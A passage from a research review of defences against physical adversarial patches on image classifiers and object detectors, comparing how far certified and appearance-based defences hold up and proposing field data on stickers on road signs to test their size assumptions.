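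$$\tfrac12(b+d-a-c), \qquad \tfrac12(c+d-a-b), \qquad \tfrac12(a+d-b-c)$$

All three are zero if the four values are equal, however bright or dark they are. A large, smooth area of the wrong colour therefore shows up only at its edges. ASD also converts the image to grey first, so it can't detect a boundary between two colours with the same grey value.

This doesn't prove that such a pattern would fool the detector. One of the adaptive attacks penalised strong detail directly, and average precision against it was still 88.0%. But AdvCaT, which is restricted to a few camouflage colours, was the most effective of the four attacks on ASD with adversarial training.

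The only classifier test used the original kind of patch, covering 10% of the image, with five different target labels. Adding ASD to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 raised the share of failed attacks from 16–76% to 79–100%, depending on the label. An attack counts as failed if the classifier doesn't output the target label, even if the label it outputs is also wrong. The paper reports no test of whole-surface textures on a classifier.

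### Patches larger than in training

REIN-EAD has no certificate that a larger patch could void, but its training also assumes a patch size. In face-recognition tests by Yang and colleagues, it became weaker when adversarial glasses were slightly larger than the training size of 10% of the image. The 3DAdv attack succeeded in 14.6% of dodging attempts when the glasses covered 10%, about as often as with smaller glasses. When they covered 12%, which made them less than a tenth wider, it succeeded in 34.0%.

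Larger glasses also hide more of the face, which could explain part of the rise in dodging. Testing plain glasses of the same sizes would show how much.

Yang and colleagues trained REIN-EAD on scanned 3D objects with patches covering 20% of the object's bounding box, and report that it stayed robust at 25% and 30%. This is a mild test, because DOA, which uses only one image, also coped with patches 1.5 times as large as those in its training. If a system doesn't crop, halving the camera's distance makes a patch four times as large in the image.

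Yang and colleagues report robustness to unfamiliar patch shapes for an object detector in a driving simulator, with the patch's area held constant. In that test, AdvCaT's camouflage also filled only a patch on the vehicle's side, so neither result shows how the system would handle a fully painted car.

### From the image file to the street

A patch loses detail when it is printed and again when it is photographed, as Wang and colleagues describe, so an attack that works in an image file may fail on the street.

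A certificate allows any pixel values inside the patch, so changes made by the printer or camera don't affect it. It can fail only if the patch's geometry violates its assumptions. Blur and rescaling can spread the sticker's edge over a few more pixels, which the defender should add to the assumed size. A defence that recognises patches by their appearance can fail even when printing has weakened the attack, because printing may also have removed the features it uses to detect them.

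The following table shows where researchers have tested the main defences.

| Kind of test | Classifiers | Object detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern added to an image file | PatchCleanser, MRCert, PatchZero, Jujutsu, *SpaNN* | ADAV, *SpaNN*, ASD |
| Simulated 3D scene | REIN-EAD | EAD, REIN-EAD, ASD |
| Photographs or video of a real attack | VisionGuard\*, Hayes's watermarking, *Local Gradients Smoothing* | ASD, Jedi, NAPGuard, *Segment and Complete*, *Local Gradients Smoothing* |

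The defences with the strongest proofs were thus tested on image files, and those that move the camera were tested in simulators. Among the classifier defences tried on real stickers, the two that clean the image did badly on Zhao and Stamm's signs. VisionGuard\* did much better on its own videos, but it can only raise an alarm.

The object-detector tests in the last row used videos of people wearing AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing, indoors and outdoors, with 192 frames for each attack. *Local Gradients Smoothing* had an average precision of 0.4% against AdvTexture and 98.8% against AdvCaT. ASD without adversarial training had 85.9% against AdvTexture and 19.0% against AdvCaT. A defender who chose between these two defences after testing only one kind of clothing would have picked the less effective one for the other.

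With adversarial training, ASD reached 100% on both patterns, but adversarial training alone reached 99.0% and 100%, so we can learn little from the videos about what ASD adds. The makers of the clothing had also optimised it against an undefended detector, whereas the rendered attacks were adaptive. The rise from 70.1% on rendered AdvTexture to 100% on the filmed version therefore can't show whether real attacks are easier to stop than simulated ones. Researchers would have to print and film the adaptive patterns to find out.

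The paper assumes that a defence that survives digital attacks will do at least as well against physical ones, because printing weakens the attack. This is reasonable for a fixed defence that ignores appearance, but the results for *Local Gradients Smoothing* show that it is unsafe to assume for other defences. Pasting a flat picture of the patch into an image can also make an attack look stronger than it is, as the AdvScene photographs showed for views from close up and at steep angles.

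### Does a limited guarantee still help?

Defenders can reply that no defence stops every attack, and that a limited guarantee still makes an attack harder. How much harder depends on which limit the attacker has to exceed.

Where people can see the object, they are more likely to notice a patch that exceeds the size limit. In an image cropped to a sign 60 centimetres wide, an attacker needs a sticker wider than 8.6 centimetres to exceed the 2% setting, and passers-by may well ignore one that size. The threshold rises to 17 centimetres with a setting for 64-pixel patches, and to 30 centimetres, half the width of the sign, with one for 112-pixel patches. The larger settings would probably deter attackers more, but PatchCleanser certifies the fewest images under them.

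An attacker can easily exceed the limit on the number of patches. Two 6-centimetre stickers have less total area than one 8.6-centimetre sticker and look no more suspicious, but a one-patch certificate doesn't cover them if they are too far apart for one mask. The attacker still has to find two small stickers that fool the defended system, which may be difficult, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it is. This is a reason to prefer protection against two small patches to protection against one large one, even though it takes more computation.

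A limit on patch size is least credible for clothing and vehicles, because their owners can cover the whole surface and a patterned shirt attracts little attention. It is more credible where the object or the sensor restricts the size, as when a face scanner rejects anyone whose face is mostly covered.

### What field data could decide

Researchers can measure how well these limits fit a particular use. For road signs, they could start with recordings from ordinary cars and note the sign's distance, its size in pixels and the accuracy of the crop each time the system makes a decision. They could then convert a sticker's width in centimetres into the range of pixel widths a defence has to handle.

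They would then need a survey of stickers, graffiti and damage on real signs, recording the size, shape, number and position of the marks and how long before somebody removes them. Most of the marks would be harmless, but they would show what an attacker could put up without prompting a repair. If about 95% of marked signs fell within a given limit, a random sample of 450 marked signs would be enough to estimate that share to within two percentage points.

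Researchers can't learn from harmless marks which arrangements fool a classifier, so they should print adaptive attacks that would go unnoticed, both as single stickers and as groups with the same total area, and photograph them over the recorded range of distances. Records of real attacks would be better, but an operator can collect them only if it saves the images from suspicious failures and inspects the objects afterwards.

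If nearly all the sticker arrangements that fool the classifier and go unnoticed are single stickers less than a seventh of the sign's width, the usual 2% setting suits cropped signs. If many are wider, defenders need larger masks and will get fewer certificates. If most consist of several small stickers, defenders should use the extra computation for combinations of masks instead of enlarging a one-patch mask set.
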